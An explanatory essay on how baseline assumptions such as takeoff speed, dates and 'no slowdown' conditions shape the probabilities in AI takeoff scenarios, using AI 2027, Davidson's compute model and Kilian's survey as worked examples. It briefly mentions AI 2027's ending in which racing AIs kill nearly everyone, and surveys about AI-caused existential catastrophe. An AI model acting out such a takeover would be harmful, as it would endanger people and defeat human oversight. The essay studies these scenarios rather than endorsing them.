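# Conditional probability and baseline assumptions in scenario-based forecasts of AI takeoff

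## Scenarios, takeoff speed and conditional probability

In scenario-based forecasting, forecasters write out one or more possible courses of events and judge how believable each one is. Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) use this method to think about AI takeoff, the period, not yet observed, in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Their judgements often assume a particular length for takeoff. A story in which governments negotiate a treaty halfway through takeoff is easy to believe if takeoff lasts ten years and hard to believe if it lasts four months. Someone who gives the story a 60% chance assuming a ten-year takeoff has stated a conditional probability, which can differ greatly from the probability that the events will happen.

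### What a scenario is

A scenario describes a course of future events, usually one of several that could happen. Planners have defined the word in so many competing ways that *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) combines parts of existing definitions instead of adding a new one. Under the combined definition, a scenario is a story or narrative description that is set in the future, refers to outside forces, and is both possible and plausible. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate change, cites a definition that also requires a coherent and internally consistent set of assumptions. The panel's 2022 glossary, reproduced in Disaster Risk Gateway's *Scenario*, adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts".

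A forecast of a single event is simpler than a scenario. It gives the probability that something will happen by a certain date, for example that an AI company will stop employing human programmers before 2030. The online textbook chapter *Scenario forecasting* (OTexts) contrasts scenarios with judgmental methods that aim at a likely outcome. Each scenario-based forecast may have a low probability, and forecasters often present a best, a middle and a worst case together to show the range.

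*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over the work of programming in early 2027 and becoming superintelligent about a year later. It has two endings. In one, the leading company keeps racing and its AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down somewhat and avoids that outcome. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely, because it could turn out false. For instance, the authors gave their fictional AIs one specific set of goals, though Lifland recalls assigning that set a probability of only about 10% or 20%.

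Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't avoid this problem. In Lifland's example, each month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary, so a writer who always chooses the more likely branch will produce a story with no extraordinary events. If the months are independent, the chance of two years without one is 0.97 to the 24th power, or about 48%. A two-year story written this way is therefore slightly more likely than not to miss at least one extraordinary event.

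Lifland calls *AI 2027* a predictive scenario, which differs from the climate panel's usage. Other AI scenarios are closer to that usage. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, describes its scenarios as "not predictive" and meant to show policymakers plausible trajectories. AI Futures Project describes its *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". A low probability is a stronger objection to a predictive scenario than to a recommendation, which only has to be achievable.

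### Takeoff speed depends on the milestones

Takeoff speed is measured by the time between two stated milestones, so a fast takeoff is a short one. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, uses "soft takeoff" for self-improvement over years or decades; the opposite is a "hard takeoff". Neither term is much use unless the starting and ending milestones are specified.

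The classic milestones for measuring takeoff come from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He measures the time from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people can, to superintelligence, which far surpasses people. Ajeya Cotra, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, finds both terms slippery and would rather measure AI's effects on the outside world. One of her measures is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, physical technology makes in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. On the fast view she describes, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months or less. In that scenario, measuring takeoff by AI's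 cognitive abilities would give a different result from measuring it by progress in machines and materials.

Tom Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures takeoff from a point before AGI, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, to the point when it could readily automate all of them. It weights the tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as the work requires. The tasks need not have been automated yet, so the measure leaves out how quickly firms adopt AI.

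Davidson calls the 20% starting point "fairly arbitrary". He thinks 5% is too low because AI could reach it through a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, and 50% is too high because AI may already have transformed the economy by then. He also considered measuring how long economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 30% a year. Growth is easier to measure, but bottlenecks could hold it down long after AI's abilities had exploded.

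To estimate the length of takeoff, he divides a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by algorithm quality) developers need to train the AI at the end of takeoff than the AI at the start. His best guess is a factor of 10,000, or four powers of ten. In a toy version, human investment alone raises the effective compute of the largest training run by about half a power of ten a year, so takeoff lasts 4 / 0.5 = 8 years. He then lets AI speed up its own development and runs a fuller model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, which gives a median of about three years.

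The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from a narrower starting milestone to a later endpoint. The start is the Automated Coder (AC), the milestone for full automation of coding at the leading AI company. A 2026 update describes AC as AI for which that company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The endpoint is superintelligence, which Lifland defines as AI whose lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median human. An intermediate milestone is "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which beats the top human experts at basically all cognitive tasks.

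Here are the central estimates that Davidson and Lifland give for several pairs of milestones:

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Central estimate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy | 100% of those tasks | 3 years | Davidson, Open Philanthropy |
| AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in software and hardware research | 100% of those tasks | 5 years | Davidson, Open Philanthropy |
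| AGI | Superintelligence | Under 1 year | Davidson, Open Philanthropy |
| AC | TED-AI | About 1.25 years | Lifland, AXRP |
| AC | Superintelligence | About 2 years | Lifland, AXRP |

Davidson's three figures reflect a single view of the future but measure different periods. The period for research is longer than the economy-wide one because research may be easier to automate, in which case AI reaches the 20% mark there sooner. Davidson expects takeoff to last less than a year when measured from AGI to superintelligence, but not on his preferred measure. CFG uses different endpoints again, defining a "discontinuous take-off" as one in which a leading developer goes from 50% automation of its AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. Two people who both say "fast takeoff" may therefore mean different periods.

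### Takeoff speed and timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a milestone. Takeoff speed, or how fast AI advances after that, is a separate question. Two forecasters can agree that AC will arrive in 2029 but disagree about whether superintelligence will follow six months or fifteen years later. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about extreme risks from AI now expect AGI very soon but a very slow takeoff.

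The choice of milestone also complicates this. According to Cotra, people with the very shortest timelines are disproportionately likely to use "AGI" for a less demanding milestone. This makes their forecast date earlier and, because they measure takeoff from that date, their predicted takeoff longer.

Takeoff speed and timeline are not independent. Cotra thinks that people who expect a slower takeoff will probably also expect a later first milestone. Similarly, in Davidson's model, takeoff is faster in expectation if AGI is easier to develop, partly because a low requirement for AGI limits the distance left to cover.

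Subtracting one median date from another is not a reliable way to estimate takeoff speed, because the result can differ from the median time between the two milestones. In the interview, recorded before *AI 2040* came out, Lifland's median date was 2032 for AC and 2035 for TED-AI, but his median for the interval between them was about 1.25 years, not three. He attributes the difference to adding two distributions with long tails.

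For example, suppose AC is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9 years away, and the further step to TED-AI is equally likely to take 0, 1 or 8 years, regardless of when AC arrives. The median wait for AC is 2 years and the median step is 1 year. The total wait for TED-AI has nine equally likely values (1, 2, 2, 3, 9, 9, 10, 10 and 17 years), with a median of 9 years. The median dates for AC and TED-AI are therefore 7 years apart, even though the median step between them is 1 year.

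### Conditional, joint and overall probability

A baseline is the takeoff speed or other fact that a forecaster takes as given when rating a scenario. In *AI 2027*, the baseline is roughly one year from the automation of coding to superintelligence. China's theft of the leading company's AI and the vote on whether to slow down both have to fit that pace. Lifland says that doubling or halving the speed of takeoff would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team changed little once it had its numerical forecasts.

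A baseline can also include an assumption about government action. The AI Futures Project now gives its dates on the condition that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it, so quoting them as unconditional predictions misrepresents them. The group admits that it was unclear about this before. Its supplementary material implied an adjustment for such slowdowns, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none.

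Probability theory has a notation that keeps these things apart. Write S for the scenario and B for the baseline.

- The conditional probability, P(S | B), is the probability of the scenario supposing that the baseline is true.
- The joint probability, P(S and B), is the probability that both are true. It equals P(S | B) × P(B).
- The overall probability, P(S), is the probability of the scenario with uncertainty about the baseline included.

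The law of total probability connects them. For a baseline that is either true or false,

P(S) = P(S | B) × P(B) + P(S | not B) × P(not B).

With more than two possible baselines, P(S) is the sum of P(S | baseline) × P(baseline) over all of them. The baselines must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility.

Take the treaty story again, with made-up figures. Let S be "the United States and China sign a treaty that limits AI before anyone builds superintelligence", and let B be "more than five years pass between AC and superintelligence". A forecaster thinks the treaty 60% likely if takeoff is that slow and 10% likely if it is not, and gives the slow takeoff a 30% chance. Then

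P(S) = 60% × 30% + 10% × 70% = 18% + 7% = 25%.

Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 1,000 imagined futures, 300 have the slow takeoff, and 180 of those include the treaty. The other 700 have a faster takeoff, and 70 of those include the treaty. In total, 250 futures include the treaty.

The forecaster's 60% is the right answer to a question about slow takeoffs only. The overall probability of a treaty is 25%, so a reader who takes the 60% for the overall probability is wrong by 35 percentage points. Multiplying 60% by the 30% probability of a slow takeoff gives 18%, the joint probability of a slow takeoff and a treaty. This is 7 points below the overall probability because the two governments could also sign a treaty during a faster takeoff.

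P(B) and P(S | B) must also measure takeoff between the same milestones. If a reader takes P(B) from someone who starts counting at 20% of cognitive tasks and gives a takeoff of more than five years a 60% chance, the sum becomes 36% + 4% = 40%. This result combines a rating made for one period with the probability of another, although it looks as plausible as the 25%.

To get from 60% to 25%, the forecaster needed the rating, the probability of the baseline, and the probability of the scenario if the baseline doesn't hold. A published scenario may include neither of those probabilities, and may express the rating itself as a word or a rank. What can a reader then infer from a rating that holds only on a stated baseline?

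## Rankings, plausibility ratings and numerical probabilities

Given a baseline assumption, forecasters can rank scenarios, rate the plausibility of each one in words or on a scale, or give each one a numerical probability. Only numerical probabilities can be used in the law of total probability, so a reader can't calculate a scenario's overall probability from rankings or plausibility ratings, even with a reliable probability for the baseline.

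### What a ranking leaves out

Suppose a forecaster assumes a one-year takeoff and ranks three mutually exclusive scenarios by likelihood: an arms race first, a secret project at one company second and a treaty third. The ranking would be the same whether the forecaster gave them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% or of 5%, 3% and 2%. In the first case one of the three is certain to happen, while in the second there is a 90% chance that none of them does.

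A reader who wants to know whether the arms race is more likely than the other two scenarios combined can't find out by adding ranks, because the gaps between ranks are unknown. The arms race is more likely if the probabilities are 60%, 20% and 10%, but not if they are 40%, 30% and 20%, though the ranking is the same in both cases.

The same problem affects anyone who wants to weigh scenarios by their impact. Suppose the arms race would do 10 units of harm and the secret project 20. If their probabilities are 50% and 30%, the expected harm is 5 units from the arms race and 6 from the secret project, so the secret project deserves more attention. If the probabilities are 60% and 20%, the expected harms are 6 and 4, and the priority reverses, even though the order of likelihood is the same in both cases.

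Averaging ranks across baselines can even put the wrong scenario first. Here are made-up figures for a treaty and an arms race, with a 70% chance of a slow takeoff and a 30% chance of a fast one:

| Scenario | If takeoff is slow | If takeoff is fast | Overall probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty | 35% (ranked 1st) | 5% (ranked 2nd) | 26% |
| Arms race | 30% (ranked 2nd) | 60% (ranked 1st) | 39% |

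The arms race is 13 percentage points more likely than the treaty, because its lead in a fast takeoff is much larger than the treaty's lead in a slow one. The treaty still has the better average rank. Weighted by the chance of each baseline, its average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3, compared with 1.7 for the arms race.

If the arms race ranks as more likely than the treaty on every possible baseline, that is enough to conclude that it is more likely overall, whatever the probabilities of the baselines. The ranks don't show how much more likely it is.

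A plausibility rating applies to one scenario at a time, so several incompatible scenarios can all be "very plausible". Readers can use such ratings to compare scenarios or to discard the least believable ones, if the rater used the words consistently. They can't add the ratings up, because they don't have to sum to 100%.

### The dispute over probabilities

Although probabilities allow much more, not all scenario writers give them. The consultant Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, traces the dispute over whether to include them back to the 1950s, when Herman Kahn and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation wrote hypothetical paths to nuclear war for the US Air Force. Kahn meant these as possibilities to plan for and saw no need for probabilities.

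Two companies later took up the method but differed on whether to assign probabilities. At General Electric, Ian Wilson's team wrote four futures for the American consumer market and attached intuitive probabilities to them. At the oil company Shell, Pierre Wack's team wrote two futures for the international oil market and refused to attach any. Wack believed that managers already relied far too heavily on statistical forecasts, and that a scenario with a probability attached would look like another forecast. Shell's approach became the better known, and Wilson later stopped using probabilities.

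Millett collects several arguments that planners in Wack's tradition make against assigning probabilities to scenarios. They argue that numbers make estimates look more precise than they are, and draw attention to the most likely scenario when an unlikely one may hold the greatest threat or opportunity. They also argue that teams can usually agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on how probable they are. These planners would rather treat all the scenarios as equally likely and prepare for each.

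But that last recommendation is also a choice of weights. If four scenarios cover every possibility, treating them as equally likely gives each one 25%. If the writers then split one scenario into two versions, each of the five gets 20%, so the scenario they split rises from 25% to a combined 40% without any new evidence.

A deeper objection is that nobody can list every way the future could go. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, argue that probability requires a complete list of possibilities in advance, which ties forecasters to what they already know. The usual remedy is to add a category called "other". They find this insufficient, because a forecaster who acknowledges unknown outcomes can still be surprised by them. I̶n̶

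 their view, risk assessors should work to move possibilities out of that category by imagining them in detail. This is a fair point about preparation. The arithmetic only needs the size of "other" to be about right, but a forecaster has little to base that number on.

The economist G. L. S. Shackle offered an alternative that doesn't need a complete list of possible outcomes. Derbyshire explains in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* that Shackle measured disbelief instead of belief. People ask themselves how surprised they would be if an outcome occurred while they still saw the world as they do now. Their answers range from zero, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to a maximum, for one that seems impossible.

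Degrees of surprise on Shackle's scale don't have to add up to any fixed total, so a forecaster can rate a new scenario without changing the old ratings. With probabilities, a forecaster who has given three scenarios 50%, 30% and 20%, and then thinks of a fourth and gives it 10%, has to lower the first three, for instance to 45%, 27% and 18%.

The drawback is that potential surprise can't substitute for a probability. A forecaster may consider both a treaty and the absence of one perfectly possible, and so assign zero surprise to each. Those two zeros don't help someone decide how much to spend on preparing for each outcome.

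Shackle thought probability unsuitable for what he called crucial decisions, which can never be repeated because making them changes the circumstances. A government's decision to halt AI development halfway through takeoff would be one. Defenders of subjective probability reply that a probability can express a degree of belief about an event that happens only once. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether a degree of belief means anything when the person holding it can't list the possible outcomes.

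According to Derbyshire, Shackle wrote to Michael Jefferson, then Shell's chief economist, of an "essential unity" between his own ideas and Shell's scenario planning. Jefferson later checked the 30 or so books on scenarios on his shelves and found that none mentioned Shackle.

Millett argues for assigning probabilities to scenarios because, in his experience, managers don't treat scenarios equally even if the writers ask them to. They favour the ones they find most interesting, which tend to reflect company culture and wishful thinking. Without stated probabilities, readers therefore supply their own weights, which nobody else can inspect. Asking for probabilities makes people explain their judgements and revise them when new information arrives. It also separates the scenarios they expect from the ones they want.

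I find this argument persuasive for decisions that involve a fixed budget, since

 any division of the money implies some weighting of the scenarios. But Millett's evidence is his own experience of more than 100 projects, most of which used a probability-based method that he helped to develop and sell. His answer to the question in his title is "Yes, when...", and his conditions concern the organisation: enough time and money, a team comfortable with probabilities, and managers who understand their limits. None of them deals with the objection that the list of futures is incomplete.

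Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin reject the choice between plausibility and probability. They trace the history of both words, in English and within scenario planning, and argue that confusion between them has led to an entrenched division between schools. They propose a wider set of ways to combine the two. For a takeoff scenario, that could mean rating the coherence of the whole story and giving probabilities only to a few well-defined events in it. Their proposal is conceptual and, they say, tentative.

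### Do people distinguish "plausible" from "probable"?

The case for plausibility assumes that the word "plausible" makes people consider a wider range of outcomes than "probable" does. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment with 264 people recruited online, all native English speakers with a degree. Each participant studied diagrams of the forces that drive two quantities, COVID-19 deaths in England and the median UK house price. They saw the current value of each (2,989 deaths a month and £264,244) and then gave a high and a low value for a date six months or a year ahead.

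The wording differed between groups. One group gave "surprising" values, another "plausible" values and another "probable" values. The researchers also varied whether a diagram was simple or complex, which turned out to have no significant effect. These are the average gaps between the high and low estimates:

| Wording | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram | Deaths, simple diagram | Deaths, complex diagram |
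| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |

"Surprising" produced clearly wider ranges for house prices. The result for deaths is less reliable. It comes almost entirely from people who saw the simple diagram. Their answers had a standard deviation of about 124,000, three times the average, so a few very large estimates probably account for much of the result.

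"Plausible" and "probable" produced similar ranges. Derbyshire and colleagues state in their abstract that the two did not differ significantly, but their detailed results show no significant difference for deaths and a small difference for house prices (p = 0.039). That p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

The participants also rated how well 11 statements fitted the word they had worked with. Those in the "surprising" group lumped the statements about plausibility and probability together, while the other two groups separated them to some extent. So people may recognise a difference in meaning and still give much the same numbers.

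The experiment measured how wide the ranges were, not how accurate they were. Participants worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas real scenario teams may spend days in discussion. Even so, the result is awkward for writers who call a scenario "plausible" to avoid making a claim about its likelihood, because many readers will probably take the word as such a claim.

### Kilian's survey of AI futures

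Kyle Kilian faced this difficulty when he surveyed people about advanced AI as a graduate student. In his project description, *AI Alternative Futures*, he asked for ratings of both plausibility and impact for a matrix like those risk analysts use. He divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, including takeoff speed, timeline and competition between countries. Each dimension had three or four possible conditions. His call for participants, *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, explains that people would rate these individual elements, not whole scenarios.

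The results appear in a manuscript by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, which the journal *Futures* published in Kilian and colleagues' 2023 version. They received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. The respondents came from universities, AI companies, risk and intelligence organisations, and online forums, so they were not a random sample of experts. Here are the average scores for takeoff speed, on a scale from 0 to 1:

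| Takeoff | Definition in the published study | Likelihood | Impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | Decades or longer | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Moderate, uncontrolled | Months to less than a decade, faster than society anticipates | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Moderate, competitive | Many months to less than a decade, anticipated and actively pursued | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | 0.45 | 0.88 |

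Fast takeoff had the highest impact score of any condition in the survey. But these definitions class the roughly one-year takeoff in *AI 2027* as moderate, so the score for fast takeoff can't be used to infer how likely respondents thought that baseline was. The definitions include no category for a takeoff of several weeks.

Respondents may also have had different lengths in mind for a fast takeoff. Under takeoff speed, the reference document *Definitions for Conditions* defines slow and moderate takeoffs but not fast ones. One version of the online form described a fast takeoff as lasting hours or days in the question and hours or weeks beside the answer.

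The four likelihood scores add up to 1.88, so they can't be probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes, which add up to at most 1. Kilian and his co-authors told respondents to rate each condition independently, and they acknowledge that not all the conditions in the survey are mutually exclusive. Yet they also call the scores percentages, and in places probabilities.

Dividing each score by 1.88 would make the scores total 100%, with fast takeoff at 24%, slow takeoff at 18% and each moderate version at 29%. Treating these figures as probabilities assumes that the four conditions cover every possibility without overlapping and that respondents overstated all of them in the same proportion. The survey offers no evidence for either assumption. It does support a ranking, with the two moderate takeoffs tied for first, followed by fast and then slow.

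The answer scale was also ambiguous, because the same version of the form gave two different sets of numbers for its verbal categories. "Very likely" meant 80% to 95% in the opening instructions and 91% to 100% further down. A respondent who thought something was 85% likely could have chosen either "very likely" or the category below it.

Kilian wrote in the project description that "the entire point is ranking", but his method required more than a rank order. He averaged the respondents' scores for each condition and then averaged the scores of pairs of conditions. Human-level AI that goes on to improve itself scored 0.51 and a competitive takeoff scored 0.55, so the pair received a likelihood score of 0.53. A joint probability can't be higher than the probability of either part, so 0.53 can't be the probability of both conditions if 0.51 is the probability of one. If the two scores were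 probabilities and the conditions were independent, the joint probability would be 0.51 × 0.55, or about 28%.

An algorithm then sorted 1,120 pairs into four clusters, which the researchers developed into scenarios. In one scenario, Emergence, a fast takeoff occurs before 2042 and a single company or government programme controls the resulting AI. The researchers describe it as somewhat unlikely, with a very high impact, but no respondent rated the scenario as a whole. The likelihood scores for its three central conditions were 0.45 for a fast takeoff, 0.42 for the date and 0.38 for centralised control. If these scores were probabilities, the combination would have at most a 38% chance, and about 7% if the conditions were independent. The scenario has further details, such as an arms race and an origin outside the West, which would lower the figure further.

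Kilian and colleagues also see a decline in the belief that a fast takeoff is the most likely kind. A single survey can't show a decline, so this claim depends on how closely the survey's questions match those in earlier work. The ratings are also about four years old and conditional on two assumptions that respondents were told to make: that AI could reach radically transformative abilities this century, and that no other catastrophe would interrupt its development.

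While he was still collecting answers, Kilian told a sceptical commenter online that he would not ask about likelihood in any future version. He said such questions led people to think about probability, which would require more precise questions. He had never meant the results to show that a fast takeoff was, for example, 80% likely.

The commenter also objected that a fast takeoff that people see coming would have very different effects from one that takes them by surprise. More precise wording about likelihood would not remove this objection. Kilian agreed. His original list had separated the two, but he had cut it from about six options to four because there were too many to rank. The impact score of 0.88 therefore covers both expected and unexpected fast takeoffs, and respondents could not say which they were rating.

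## How a takeoff speed becomes the baseline

Scenario writers seldom state a takeoff speed as a separate assumption. They usually introduce it through some other condition. Four kinds of condition are common in work on advanced AI: a background event happens, nobody interferes with AI development, a particular outcome has occurred, or governments adopt a particular policy. Each condition makes some speeds more likely and others less likely, so two forecasters can use the same milestones and still give probabilities that shouldn't be added together.

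### A background event: AGI by 2100

Davidson's probabilities for the length of takeoff are conditional on AGI arriving by 2100. The second column below shows his best guess on his preferred measure, the time between AI being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and being able to do 100%. The other columns show how his answer changes if AGI needs far less computation than he expects, or if he counts only tasks in AI research and development.

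| Takeoff lasts less than | Best guess | If AGI needs 100,000 times less computation | Counting AI research tasks only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 10% | not given | not given |
| 1 year | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% | 70% |

Davidson's percentages are cumulative. On his best guess, takeoff has a 25% chance of lasting between one and three years (50% minus 25%) and a 20% chance of lasting more than ten. He warned that the numbers were still changing and that the three-month figure was especially shaky. They date from 2023, so they are more useful as an example of a condition than as a current forecast.

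Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100 makes takeoff look faster. Davidson finds it hard to produce a takeoff of more than ten years in his model unless training AGI with 2020 algorithms would have taken at least 10^38 operations, a hundred times his median estimate. AGI that difficult to train would also tend to arrive late, so a forecaster who excludes every future in which AGI comes after 2100 excludes a disproportionate number of slow takeoffs.

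How much this matters depends on the share of futures in which AGI arrives after 2100. Suppose AGI always arrives eventually, and only 5% of the takeoffs after 2100 last less than a year. If AGI arrives by 2100 in 80% of futures, the overall chance of such a short takeoff is 25% × 80% + 5% × 20% = 21%, close to the original 25%. If it arrives by then in only half of them, the chance falls to 15%.

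### No interference: the forecasts behind *AI 2027*

The forecasts published alongside *AI 2027* use a stricter condition. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. By their definition, the company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies of the AI for each of its research engineers, and each copy finishes tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

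The forecasters assumed that no large-scale catastrophe, such as a pandemic, a nuclear war or a solar flare, would happen before the AI milestones they were forecasting. They also assumed that neither governments nor companies would deliberately slow AI development, and that nothing would significantly disrupt supply chains. Most of these events would delay AI, so leaving them out makes the forecast dates earlier.

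The AI Futures Project put the same kind of condition on its 2026 dates, that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Any takeoff speed that a reader derives from those dates is therefore conditional on nobody slowing development. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose takeoff lasts less than a year in 50% of futures without a slowdown or disaster, but in only 10% of futures with one. If the chance of a slowdown or disaster is 40%, the overall chance of a takeoff that short is 50% × 60% + 10% × 40% = 34%.

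Davidson's probabilities, by contrast, allow for deliberate slowdowns. He gave about 40% to a takeoff of more than five years partly because people might become worried and slow down. His estimate of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence, however, assumes that nobody chooses to go slower. A reader who weights a rating from *AI 2027* by Davidson's 25% for a takeoff of less than a year would be mixing a probability that excludes slowdowns with one that allows for them.

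It isn't even clear that all the *AI 2027* forecasts follow their own stated condition. Lifland and Jurkovic built two models. One extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The other starts from AI's results on a set of research engineering tasks and adds time for the abilities that those tasks don't test. They then gave an "all-things-considered" forecast that also took account of influences outside the models, including geopolitics and the wider economy. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied estimates from professional forecasters. These were the median dates for a superhuman coder in April 2025:

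| Forecaster | Task-length model | Research-task model | All things considered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 |
| FutureSearch | not given | 2032 | 2033 |

The forecast's heading rules out a government slowdown, but a forecaster who adjusts for geopolitics could well include one. Lifland's two or three extra years may therefore include some time for such a slowdown, and the published table doesn't separate that time from what he added for other reasons.

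There is also no threshold for what counts as a slowdown. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), refers to actual slowdowns in response to Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. If any delay that a company chooses counts, the condition has already failed and the forecasts no longer apply. If only a delay of a year or more counts, the condition still holds. Without a threshold, forecasters can't agree on a probability for the condition, and readers can't tell when to stop using forecasts that depend on it.

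### One story needs one date

The published forecasts are distributions with wide ranges around each median, but a story has to follow one course of events, month by month. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had a superhuman coder arrive in 2027. They explained in a note added that November that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year, and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

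The most likely year can come before the median year when the distribution has a long tail of later dates. For example, a forecaster might give the superhuman coder a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% spread thinly over later years. The modal year is then 2027, while the median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. An author who wants the most likely single year will choose 2027, even though the coder has an 80% chance of arriving in some other year and a 70% chance of arriving later.

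Lifland's all-things-considered forecast had a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2026 to beyond 2050. This puts the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 somewhere between 10% and 50%, so one of the scenario's own authors thought its central date was more likely to be too early than too late. (A later model, in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), moved full coding automation back by a further three to five years.)

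The introduction to *AI 2027* suggests that the exercise is conditional. It compares predicting "how superhuman AI in 2027 would go" to predicting how a third world war in that year would go, and cites the value of military exercises about Taiwan. Officers who play out an invasion of Taiwan in 2027 learn something about how it might unfold, but not how likely it is. Similarly, the detail in the scenario is mostly evidence about what would follow if the superhuman coder arrived on that schedule.

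Comparing the two endings doesn't reveal the assumed speed either. The more hopeful ending, written second, branches from roughly the same premises as the first. The comparison shows the effect of a different decision late in the story, after the same rapid automation of AI research. Someone who gives each ending a 50% chance is assuming that this automation has happened on schedule, and still hasn't estimated how likely that is.

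Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped to critique *AI 2040*, recommended removing the dates because readers would fix on the year and miss the details. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that a story like this needs dates and that critics would ridicule one without them. Dates help readers find the baseline, since they can calculate a takeoff speed from the gap between two dated milestones. A story without dates would still depend on a speed, because governments would still have to react before or after each advance, but readers would have to guess what it was.

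Another option is to write several stories at different speeds. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* has five core scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether a single actor dominates AI development or several compete, and in how fast AI advances. In the fast scenarios, AI automates AI research and abilities grow rapidly towards fully autonomous, general-purpose agents. In the gradual ones, progress plateaus and gives way to narrower systems for specific applications.

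This makes the assumed speed visible and lets readers give each speed their own weight, but CFG's speed variable also changes the kind of AI that develops. Slow but steady progress to general-purpose agents, which is roughly what Davidson's longer takeoffs involve, fits neither description well.

### Why a date also implies a speed

*AI 2027* combines an early date with a one-year takeoff. A reader who thinks the date is too early can move it back a few years and keep the one-year takeoff only if date and speed are independent. In Davidson's estimates they are not, because the lower computing requirement that brings AGI sooner also raises the chance of a takeoff of less than a year from 25% to 40%.

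The table below uses made-up probabilities with the same tendency. "Early" means takeoff begins before 2032, and "short" means it lasts less than a year.

| | Short takeoff | Longer takeoff | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early start | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Late start | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Total | 25% | 75% | 100% |

A short takeoff has a 25% chance overall, but the chance is 20 / 50 = 40% given an early start and 5 / 50 = 10% given a late one. A reader who changes the early start to a late one but keeps the short takeoff goes from a combination with a 20% chance to one with a 5% chance, the rarest in the table.

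If a writer instead chooses a longer takeoff, perhaps to leave time for a treaty, the chance of an early start falls from 50% to 30 / 75 = 40%. A reader who treated the start and length of the takeoff as independent would also misjudge the joint probabilities. Multiplying the totals gives 50% × 25% = 12.5% for an early start with a short takeoff, but the table has 20%.

The gap between mode and median therefore affects the scenario's takeoff speed as well as its date. *AI 2027* is set in its authors' modal year, which is earlier than their medians, and futures with early dates tend to have fast takeoffs. A one-year takeoff may be a sensible assumption for a 2027 start but much less sensible for a 2040 start.

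This connection is only a tendency. If AGI needs little computation but governments hold development back for a decade, an early start is followed by a long takeoff. *AI 2040* describes such a future.

### An outcome: a catastrophe has occurred

Some forecasters assume an outcome and then estimate how likely each path to it is. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, 2021) asked researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's potential. The researchers then divided their probability among several scenarios for how it had happened.

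This is a sensible way to find out which dangers experts would work on first, but it hides any disagreement about the chance of a catastrophe. Two respondents might both give a scenario a 20% probability, given that a catastrophe occurs. If one puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and the other at 50%, their overall probabilities for the scenario are 2% and 10%.

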